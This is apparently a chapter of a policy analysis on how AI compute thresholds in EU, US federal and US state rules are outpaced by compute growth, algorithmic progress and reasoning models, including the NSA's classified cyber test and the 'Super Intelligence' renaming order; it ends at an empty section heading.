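Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown roughly 1.5-fold a year since 2023. The product of the two, 5.2, roughly accounts for the trend. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations in March 2023, and Grok-3 took 22 times as many 23 months later, which is also about fivefold a year.

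At that pace, the compute of the largest runs doubles every five months. The old supercomputer threshold doubled about every 15 months, which was enough to keep up with ordinary processors. To keep pace with the largest training runs, the EU's threshold would have had to rise about 125-fold between December 2023 and December 2026, to 1.25 × 10^27. It was still 10^25 in September 2026. The Commission can amend it, but the Act has no formula for doing so automatically (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

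At 35 percent of peak speed, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips take about 33 days to do 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. If the whole site could work on one model at the same efficiency, it would pass the EU's threshold in a little over five hours and the American one in just over two days.

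AI companies spend only part of their computing budget on the final training run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023, but that spending also covers research and serving customers. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You says companies spend heavily on experiments to find out which training recipes work best. Those experiments are a large part of why the same ability keeps getting cheaper.

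### The same ability for less computation

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" for improvements in model design, data and training methods that let a developer reach a given ability with fewer operations. If the number needed falls threefold each year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would have taken 10^25 by about December 2025, a tenth of the compute that triggered reporting.

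The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text, and found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months. The uncertainty range was 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of between 1.8- and 5.3-fold.

Text prediction is a narrow measure, so later work used benchmarks of problem-solving. But a benchmark that separates the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this with a statistical model that rates each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, the paper compares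 models that had never been tested on the same benchmark, and works out how much training different models needed to reach the same ability. Its estimates of algorithmic progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The news site Aigazine gives the range as three- to eightfold a year, and puts a separate 2025 estimate by the researcher Aaron Scher at about tenfold, with much higher values possible depending on the method.

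The highest figure, about sixtyfold, also comes from Scher, in an analysis he published in December 2025. He compared the training compute of the first model to reach a given ability with that of the most efficient models that matched it later.

| Yearly gain | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 | What the estimate measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 25 months | Compute needed for a fixed score at predicting text |
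| 8 | 13 months | Compute needed for a fixed ability across many benchmarks (top of the range) |
| 10 | 12 months | Scher's central estimate |
| 60 | 7 months | First model to reach an ability against the cheapest later match |

These estimates measure slightly different things. The low one reflects how quickly training methods improved in general. Scher's highest one also includes what followers gain from knowing that something is possible and from learning from the leaders' models, and choosing the most efficient followers raises it further. That makes it a poor guide to how fast the frontier moves. But a regulator who wants to know how long a threshold will cover models with a dangerous ability needs to know how fast followers catch up, and for that the threefold figure is probably too low.

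Epoch AI's newer table allows a rough check. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's benchmark scores into one number using the Rosetta Stone method.

| Model | Release | Training operations | Estimate accurate within | ECI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10-fold | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 30-fold | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 30-fold | 150 |
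| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 10-fold | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 10-fold | 148 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10-fold | 150 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched GPT-5 eight and a half months later with about a seventh of the compute. That implies a yearly gain in compute efficiency of about 15-fold, but both compute estimates are too uncertain to put much weight on the figure. The overall pattern is more reliable because it does not depend on one pair of models. The three Chinese models all scored at least about as high as Grok 4, with estimated compute below the EU's threshold. Grok 4 used the most compute but was not markedly better than smaller models, and Transformer reports that some people blame its lack of the algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

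DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 3 percent of the EU's threshold, so its legal position depends on figures only DeepSeek has. If the estimate is right, the law presumes that GPT-5 poses systemic risk but does not presume the same of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has equal measured ability and weights anyone can download, though the Commission could still designate it individually. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones. In October, the gap in cyber skills was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI.

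As budgets grow, models that are no longer among the most advanced cross a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it, and a group of researchers led by Erben has recommended 10^26 for the EU. Better methods let strong models stay below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. By Epoch's estimates, raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would exclude GPT-5, while DeepSeek's equivalent is already below the current one. American officials never faced this choice with supercomputers, because they regulated rated speed itself and all the pressure was to raise the limit.

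### Ability that training compute leaves out

Since OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models in September 2024, developers have relied much more on inference. A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers, and a company can also have a model attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. None of this adds to the training total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU, American and British approaches and finds that none of them addresses inference. It suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in one that uses more computation per question.

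Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, illustrate the difference. They were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their ability scores as 127 and 149. Epoch's June 2026 table lists them at about 129 and 147, a gap of 18 points, which is three years of progress at the pace of models without reasoning.

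Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which trains a model further by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Those operations count towards the EU's threshold, because the Act's recitals include training after the first stage. But lawmakers chose 10^25 by looking at models that had gained most of their ability in that first stage, pre-training. The threshold counts every operation equally, even where one spent on reinforcement learning adds far more ability.

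It is unclear how much inference alone contributed. Epoch AI notes that companies increased inference, reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning over the same few months, so the data cannot separate their effects. One index, built from the coding test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this may be because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

A regulator could not easily fix the omission by adding inference to the count. Users run a model for years after training ends, and a developer cannot know in advance how much computation a customer will spend on one hard problem. The count would lose the main practical advantage of training compute, which is that a company can work it out before it starts. Price does not offer much protection either, because the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending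 on the level, according to Epoch AI. A way of using a model that only a rich laboratory can afford this year may be routine in two years.

Models also learn from one another's outputs, a practice called distillation. Under the EU's recitals, a model's compute total includes the operations used to generate synthetic training data, but the recitals do not mention the operations used to train the "teacher" model that generated it. Generating text takes far less computation than training a model to write well, so the "student" model's total includes only a small part of the computation behind its ability. The January 2025 US control on model weights would have counted some of the teacher's training, but it was never enforced.

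### A faster fall in pretraining loss

New evidence on the speed of progress came from OpenAI in November 2026. Developers can measure a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has never seen, before any reinforcement learning. Loss is often converted to perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between when it predicts the next token. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record of these measurements and proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models (Pachocki, 2026).

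*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, which is like going from 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a paper from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the earlier pace, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years.

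Part of the jump may come from a backlog of research. The pseudonymous LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the spring 2026 model in similar terms. Older data give this some support, because the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was as large as three and a half years of average progress. If gw is right, the average rate of progress over several years matters more than the rate since February.

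The recorded losses do not show how much of the improvement came from more computation and how much from better methods, and a compute threshold would capture only the gains from computation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR commenter who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large component of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, the thresholds have become less reliable indicators of ability faster in 2026 than the older estimates imply.

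Broader measures of ability have not shown the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news summary, reports a possible explanation that METR offers as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. Models may differ in how well they use extra output when they work through a problem. Better pre-training and better reasoning would then add to ability separately, so progress in one need not show up as faster progress overall.

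Regulators who relied on loss would also miss some progress. Loss would reflect a better training method, which a count of operations cannot, but Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A rule based on loss alone would therefore have treated GPT-4o and o3 as equals. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and published his company's record in reply to Pachocki's.

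### The 2024 debate in hindsight

Researchers were already debating compute thresholds two years before these figures came out. In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended them as an initial filter. They argued that training compute correlates with ability, that developers can calculate it before training, and that outsiders can in principle verify it. A threshold also spares small developers, who cannot afford such large training runs. Heim and Koessler thought that crossing the threshold should prompt a closer look at the model, and that tests, rather than the compute figure, should determine which safeguards it needed.

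Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, criticised the policy in general that same year, calling the thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Small models were already beating much larger ones from a year or two earlier, and she thought governments overestimated how well anyone could predict what a model of a given size would do. As Ansari summarises her argument, risk does not rise steadily with compute, and the relationship between them keeps changing. She suggested thresholds that change as the field does and combine compute with other measures of risk.

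Later evidence has supported Hooker's argument that the relationship between compute and ability is unstable. The DeepSeek and Kimi models are larger examples of the pattern she described in small models, and reasoning models gave developers a way to add ability that hardly existed when she wrote. But the correlation that Heim and Koessler relied on has not disappeared. Epoch's estimates of compute from benchmark scores come within a factor of 2.2 on average, which would not be possible if the two were unrelated. The method works because Epoch compares models of similar efficiency and leaves out reasoning models. So compute still ranks models of the same generation and type reasonably well, but it ranks models from different years badly.

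A compute filter can stop too many models or let through ones that needed inspection. The second failure is more serious for Heim and Koessler's position, because nobody tests the models the filter lets through, and by 2026 this failure had become common enough to matter. Their broader advice has held up better than the threshold numbers. Under the EU's system, officials can designate a model below the threshold and a company can contest its classification above it, which makes the system closer to an initial filter than to the rigid rule Hooker criticized. It works only if the Commission regularly reviews models below the threshold. Ansari similarly argues that compute remains useful for a first screening but cannot be used to regulate what happens once a model is in use.

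### The Commission's guidelines of July 2025

On 18 July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on which models and companies the Act's rules on general-purpose models covered. It had to apply those rules from August. The guidelines kept the 10^25 threshold and added two more numbers.

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do many different tasks and sets no compute threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or produce images or video from text. A model above that figure can still be too narrow to qualify, such as one that plays chess or simulates the weather. This avoids the problem Wang and colleagues worried about, in which a compute threshold covers a climate model. Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation,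 adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The Commission treats 10^23 operations of training compute as an indication that a model is general-purpose. GPT-3 had already used three times as much in 2020. By May 2025 at least 324 models were probably above 10^23, according to Epoch AI, and a hundred H100s can reach it in about a month, so the threshold was never meant to pick out the leading models. Its problem is the opposite of the 10^25 threshold's, because it might miss models that perform well despite using little compute. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold each year, matching the GPT-4 of March 2023 would take about 3 × 10^23 operations in December 2026, still above the threshold. If it falls tenfold each year, the figure would be about 4 × 10^21, far below it. The Commission can still treat such a model as general-purpose,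 because the threshold is only an indication, but the developer may not realise that it has any duties.

The other new threshold applies to companies that modify someone else's model. Without some limit, every business that adapted a model to its own documents could have taken on a provider's duties. Under the guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and its duties then cover only the modification. For a model as large as GPT-5, a third is about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, more than OpenAI probably used for all of GPT-4. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it is about 3.2 × 10^24, roughly ten times GPT-3's total. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model.

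The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would reach these levels at first and expected more to do so later. Its rule resembles the allowance for fine-tuning open-weight models in the American weight control. Both measure how much computing the modifier did, but reinforcement learning has shown that a modest amount of further training can change what a model can do. Unlike the 10^25 threshold, the one-third threshold rises as models grow, so modifiers can do more before they have any duties. Unless the computing used for modification grows as quickly as the computing used to train the original models, fewer companies will fall under the rule each year.

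## US model categories after January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, which ended the federal duty to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No single category has replaced it. The White House budget office rewrote its labels for the government's own uses of AI, and California and New York put the 10^26 threshold into state law. In June 2026 Trump assigned the National Security Agency to decide, with a classified test, which models have advanced hacking abilities. In September he told agencies to call the whole technology "Super Intelligence", but so far only the name has changed.

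### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

The revocation was one line in an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's directives. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a regulation to give the reporting duty a firmer legal basis and require companies to report every quarter. The proposal kept the threshold for models at 10^26 operations but raised the network-speed threshold for computing clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Commerce never issued a final version.

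A finished regulation would have been harder to remove than an order, but it might not have achieved more. The January 2025 regulation controlling model weights stayed on the books for 22 months while officials declined to enforce it.

Biden's category lasted less than 15 months. xAI must have done most of the training for Grok-3, which passed the threshold of 10^26 operations, while companies still had to report planned training runs. The reporting requirement ended at about the time companies first had training runs large enough to report.

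Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a short replacement order. It set a national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. The order took its definition of AI from an existing statute and set no threshold for especially capable models.

### "High-impact AI" in federal agencies

Biden's order had also led to rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a memo with two categories, and many systems fell into both. AI was "rights-impacting" if an agency relied on its output as a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, privacy, or access to things like housing, credit or public benefits. It was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic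 assets.

In April 2025 OMB replaced that memo and merged the two categories into one, "high-impact AI". The new category covers any AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. Environmental damage is no longer on the list of harms, but otherwise the category covers much the same systems as before, and the duties changed more than the coverage did.

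| Duty | March 2024 | April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test the system before using it | Both categories | Yes |
| Write an impact assessment | Both categories | Yes |
| Monitor the system, train staff and provide human oversight | Both categories | Yes |
| Look for and reduce discrimination | Rights-impacting | No separate duty |
| Seek feedback | Rights-impacting, from affected groups | Yes, from users and the public |
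| Offer human review or an appeal | Rights-impacting | Yes, where appropriate |
| Let people opt out in favour of a human | Rights-impacting, where practicable | No |
| Deadline for compliance | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Suppose an agency uses software to flag benefit claims that might be fraudulent, and staff usually stop payment on flagged claims. The system counted as rights-impacting in 2024 and counts as high-impact now. The agency still has to test it and give claimants a way to appeal. It no longer has to offer claimants a human caseworker from the start, or check specifically whether the software flags some ethnic groups more often, although its impact assessment should still discuss civil rights.

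The first set of duties applied for four months before OMB replaced them, and agencies then had another year to meet the second set. The 2025 memo also exempts small, time-limited pilots that an agency's chief AI officer approves. The two definitions differ little, so comparing them alone would miss these changes.

These categories bind federal agencies and have no direct effect on private companies. No new federal reporting duty replaced the one that had applied to developers of the largest models, and state legislatures acted instead.

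### The old number in state law

California's legislature had passed an earlier bill in 2024, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked academics for the study that became *The California Report*.

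A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It defines a "frontier model" as a general model trained with more than that amount, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous year.

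Since 1 January 2026, California has required any developer of a frontier model to publish a report when it releases one and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

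The revenue threshold spares universities and start-ups the heavier paperwork, and accountants can check revenue more easily than outsiders can check training compute. But a company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations without having to publish a safety framework. A rich company whose model took 10^25 operations, about as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would have no duties under either threshold, however capable the model.

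Combining the compute and revenue thresholds slows the growth in the number of firms California has to supervise as models multiply. The heavier duties fall on companies, and far fewer companies than models will pass 10^26 operations. But the revenue threshold is fixed in dollars, so it will become easier to reach as prices and AI sales rise.

California's legislators expected the definitions in SB 53 to become outdated, so the law requires the state's Department of Technology to review them every year and recommend updates, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department can only advise, so changing the threshold will take another act of the legislature. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself.

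New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act passed in June 2025 with a threshold that combined 10^26 operations with $100 million in computing costs. It also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. This clause addressed one of the main ways a capable model can stay below a compute threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the $500 million revenue test. The law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and was set to take effect on 1 January 2027.

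The Trump administration wants a single national policy instead. A December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, so the state thresholds last until a court or Congress overrides them or the states change them. Biden's threshold therefore remains in state law, although the order that created it is no longer in force.

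### The NSA's classified test

By the spring of 2026 the administration had its own reason to look at models before release. The order that followed treated AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but cancelled the event. Fortune (2026) reported that he told reporters the US was leading China and everyone else, and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

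President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The May draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before its developer shared it with others. The final order cut this to 30 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Both versions ruled out mandatory licensing.

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework around it. A developer that takes part would go through roughly these steps:

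1. It asks the government, possibly while still developing a model, whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The agencies assess the model's cyber capabilities using classified benchmarks. The director of the NSA, which conducts electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether it passes the threshold, after consulting other officials such as the president's science adviser.
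3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to other "trusted partners", which it has chosen together with the government, so that they can use it to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait considerably longer, depending on how long the developer limits the model to those partners.

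The designation brings benefits as well as scrutiny. Trump's order also told Homeland Security's cyber agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Earlier American categories had mostly marked technology that the government wanted to keep from someone, but here officials want selected defenders to have these capabilities before attackers acquire them too.

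| Category | What puts a model in it | Who decides | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dual-use foundation model (federal, 2023–25) | More than 10^26 training operations, under the interim test | The developer, from its own count | Reports to the Commerce Department |
| Frontier model (California, from 2026) | More than 10^26 training operations | The developer, from its own count | Public reports, plus a safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million |
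| Covered frontier model (federal, from June 2026) | Results on a classified cyber test | The director of the NSA | Up to 30 days' early access for the government, if the developer agrees |

Testing a model's hacking ability solves the worst problem with the compute threshold. An efficiently trained model that hacks as well as a much larger one should get the same result. So should a model that gained its skill from reinforcement learning, or from more computation per question if the testers allow enough of it. But the new category covers fewer dangers than Biden's definition, which also included models that could help with biological and other weapons or evade human control. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was not very good at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

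The test also deprives developers of the early warning that a compute count gives, because a company cannot know how a model will do on a test it has never seen and has to ask.

### How voluntary is it?

The order may not be read as creating a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model, and it sets no penalty for developers that stay out. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) still describes it as building "significant institutional architecture" and as this administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The law firm's title refers to a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications". Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) goes further and calls it a de facto licensing system.

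Large developers have reasons to cooperate regardless of the order's text. They sell to the government and depend on it for export licences, and Trump changed the rules for Nvidia's H20 chip twice in four months through private dealings with the company. But a developer that releases a model without going through the framework breaks no law, so the framework is not a licensing system in the ordinary sense. Whether it works like one in practice will depend on how much pressure officials put on reluctant companies, and most of that pressure would be hard to see from outside.

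The agencies reportedly finished the framework in August but had not published it by 13 October. Conner said that day that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests models before release.

Open-weight models are reportedly excluded, although the order itself makes no such distinction. Including them would be difficult in practice, because a developer that publishes its weights has no natural stage at which only trusted partners have the model, and the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies that are unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA. But the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber skills by only six to seven months. If the NSA judges a closed model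 dangerous enough to review in January, an open-weight model with similar skills could be free to download by the summer without review. The framework can therefore give defenders about half a year to patch their systems, but it cannot keep those skills scarce.

The government could easily regulate American open-weight developers. Nobody can recall their weights after release, so checking a model beforehand is more useful for them than for a company that can add safeguards to its own service. The Commerce Department exempted open-weight models from its January 2025 export control partly because they lagged behind closed ones, and that reason weakens as the gap narrows.

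### Should the threshold be secret?

The order does not explain why the benchmarks are classified, but several reasons are apparent. If the questions were public, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would mean little. The most realistic hacking tests use weaknesses in real systems, which the government would not want to advertise. Foreign intelligence services would also learn something about what the NSA can defend against if they knew what it can measure. And officials can revise a classified test as quickly as attackers change their methods, without a public comment period or a six-month wait like the one Congress once imposed on supercomputer rules.

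The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against the current arrangement. The public has no definition of a covered frontier model, and the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so outsiders cannot catch mistakes. There are also no published criteria for choosing trusted partners, although that status gives a company early access to the strongest models.

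The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and those run by the MITRE Corporation, as third-party assessors. These centres already have secure facilities, work for the agencies involved, and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The Federation concedes that another assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres are already under contract. It also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish criteria for trusted partners.

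An extra assessor would probably catch technical errors but would be less useful against a biased or politically convenient decision, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and pays for much of their work. The assessors' findings would presumably be classified, so the public would know no more than before.

The arguments for secrecy apply mainly to the test questions. An examining board keeps its questions secret but publishes the syllabus. The NSA could similarly describe the level of skill it is looking for, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended software without human help. It could also announce how many models it has designated and when it last changed the threshold. None of this would help a developer cheat, and it would tell foreign governments little they could not guess.

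Without such information, outsiders cannot see how the category changes. If the NSA keeps the threshold at a fixed level of skill, the number of covered models will grow until it includes ordinary commercial ones, as happened with desktop computers under the 1996 export limits. If the NSA raises the threshold to follow the leading models, it will stop reviewing models with skills it considered dangerous a year earlier. GAO could criticise presidents for raising the supercomputer threshold because the number was public and Congress required a written justification for each change. Nobody outside the government can yet do the same for covered frontier models, or even tell whether a model went unreviewed because it fell below the threshold or because its developer declined to take part. New York had the same problem with its rules on hiring software. The order also creates no rights enforceable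 in court.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, reports, websites and policy documents. Trump had proposed the name at the United Nations the week before, then put it to a vote among his social media followers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the name beat "superior intelligence" with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. The names of six technology executives, including the heads of Google, Anthropic and Meta, also appear on the signature page.

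The White House argued that the old name no longer fits because today's systems do far more than imitate human thinking. The industry, however, has long used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in practically every field.

The order gives Super Intelligence the US Code's existing definition of artificial intelligence (15 U.S.C. 9401(3)), which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Spam filters and software that predicts which patients will miss an appointment both qualify, and federal officials must now describe them as Super Intelligence.

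Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, points out that the order changes federal terminology but not the scope of federal law. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their old wording unless someone amends them. An agency that bought appointment software in 2025 under a contract for "artificial intelligence" might call it "Super Intelligence" in a 2026 press release, but its duties under OMB's high-impact rules would stay the same. In most of the drift in American AI law, the wording has stayed fixed while its effect has changed.

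The scope could still change. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition of Super Intelligence for Congress, including possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. The deadline was 28 November, and no draft seems to have become public by early December. Keeping the existing definition under the new name would change nothing, but limiting it to the most capable systems would remove ordinary software from the laws that depend on it. Wiley lists several laws that a new definition could affect, including the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and those that authorise NIST's work on AI standards.

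Federal law has more than one definition of AI. OMB's memos use the one in a 2018 defence act, so Congress could rewrite the definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) without changing what counts as high-impact AI under the memos.

Agencies have mostly followed the order, but unevenly. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found a State Department page that presents a supply-chain initiative as the department's main effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced research awards for "Super Intelligence" in science, but half of the 12 projects from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. Trump has called people who still use the old term "the enemy".

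Newsom issued his own order on 30 September, telling California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government does. Companies will therefore see different names for the same technology in state and federal documents. Wiley warns that federal terms may also diverge from those in international standards and companies' own compliance programmes. The main risk is that companies will misread documents. For example, a firm that uses simple AI to screen invoices could see guidance from the administration's Super Intelligence Task Force and reasonably assume that it applied only to the most advanced systems.

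Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for a leading language model that has reached superintelligence or come close to it. His definition would cover few systems or none, while Trump's covers spam filters. If the two definitions were enacted in different statutes, the same words would refer to very different groups of systems, and a company would have to read each definition to find out whether it had any duties.

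## How far the decay of a category can be predicted

As soon as a regulator sets a threshold, anyone can estimate when ordinary products will pass it, because chip speeds and training budgets grow at measurable rates. These estimates have been off by a factor of two or more, some too early and some too late. They are accurate enough for a regulator to decide how soon to review the threshold, but they don't help predict changes that politicians make for other reasons.

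### How long a threshold should hold

The estimate needs three numbers: the threshold, the level an ordinary product reaches today, and the yearly growth of that level. Growth multiplies, so the gap has to be a ratio:

holding time in years = log(threshold ÷ ordinary product) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose a threshold is set at eight times the performance of an ordinary product, and that performance doubles every 15 months. Ordinary products should reach the threshold after three doublings, or 45 months. Officials who wanted it to last five years would have to set it at 16 times the performance of an ordinary product.

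The supercomputer controls allow a test of prediction because GAO recorded the ratings of many machines. Both the controls' threshold and the speed of home computers doubled about every 15 months on average. The White House (2000) reported in February of that year that ordinary microprocessors had become eight times as fast since its 1995 decision to relax the controls, which is a similar pace.

| Threshold (MTOPS) | Ordinary product at the start | Estimated to hold until | What happened |
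| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7,000, civilian buyers | Machines of 4,000 to 5,000, late 1995 | August 1996 to January 1997 | Eight-processor servers had passed it by October 1999 |
| 2,000, military buyers | Pentium II desktop at 408, September 1998 | July 2001 | Single desktop chips had passed it by October 1999 |
| 12,300, civilian buyers | Eight-processor server at 8,983, October 1999 | May 2000 | Intel expected such a server to reach 12,251 in July 2000 |

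The estimate for the 7,000 MTOPS threshold was years too early because of its starting figure. In 1995 the Stanford team described machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS as already widespread and uncontrollable, and expected machines of 7,000 to be so by 1997. GAO found no data to support either statement. The team's test of when a machine became hard to track was vague, with a cut-off anywhere from 200 units sold to several thousand.

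The estimate for desktops was nearly two years too late because chip designers increased the work a chip does in each clock cycle. By GAO's figures, a Pentium II was rated at about 1.2 MTOPS per megahertz, a Pentium III at about 2.3 and Motorola's G4 at about 6.2. Desktop ratings then grew more slowly, from 1,710 MTOPS for a fast Pentium III in late 1999 to between 6,000 and 12,000 in 2004, doubling every 20 to 31 months. The average doubling time of 15 months shows neither the jump nor the slowdown.

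Officials also changed their idea of an ordinary machine. President Bush based the threshold of 190,000 MTOPS that he set in January 2002 on a 32-processor server, at a time when GAO could find only one company making one. If an eight-processor server had remained the yardstick, that threshold would have lasted until about the middle of 2005. The holding time can show when a threshold stops fitting the market, but not when a president will change it.

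### The same estimate for 10^26 operations

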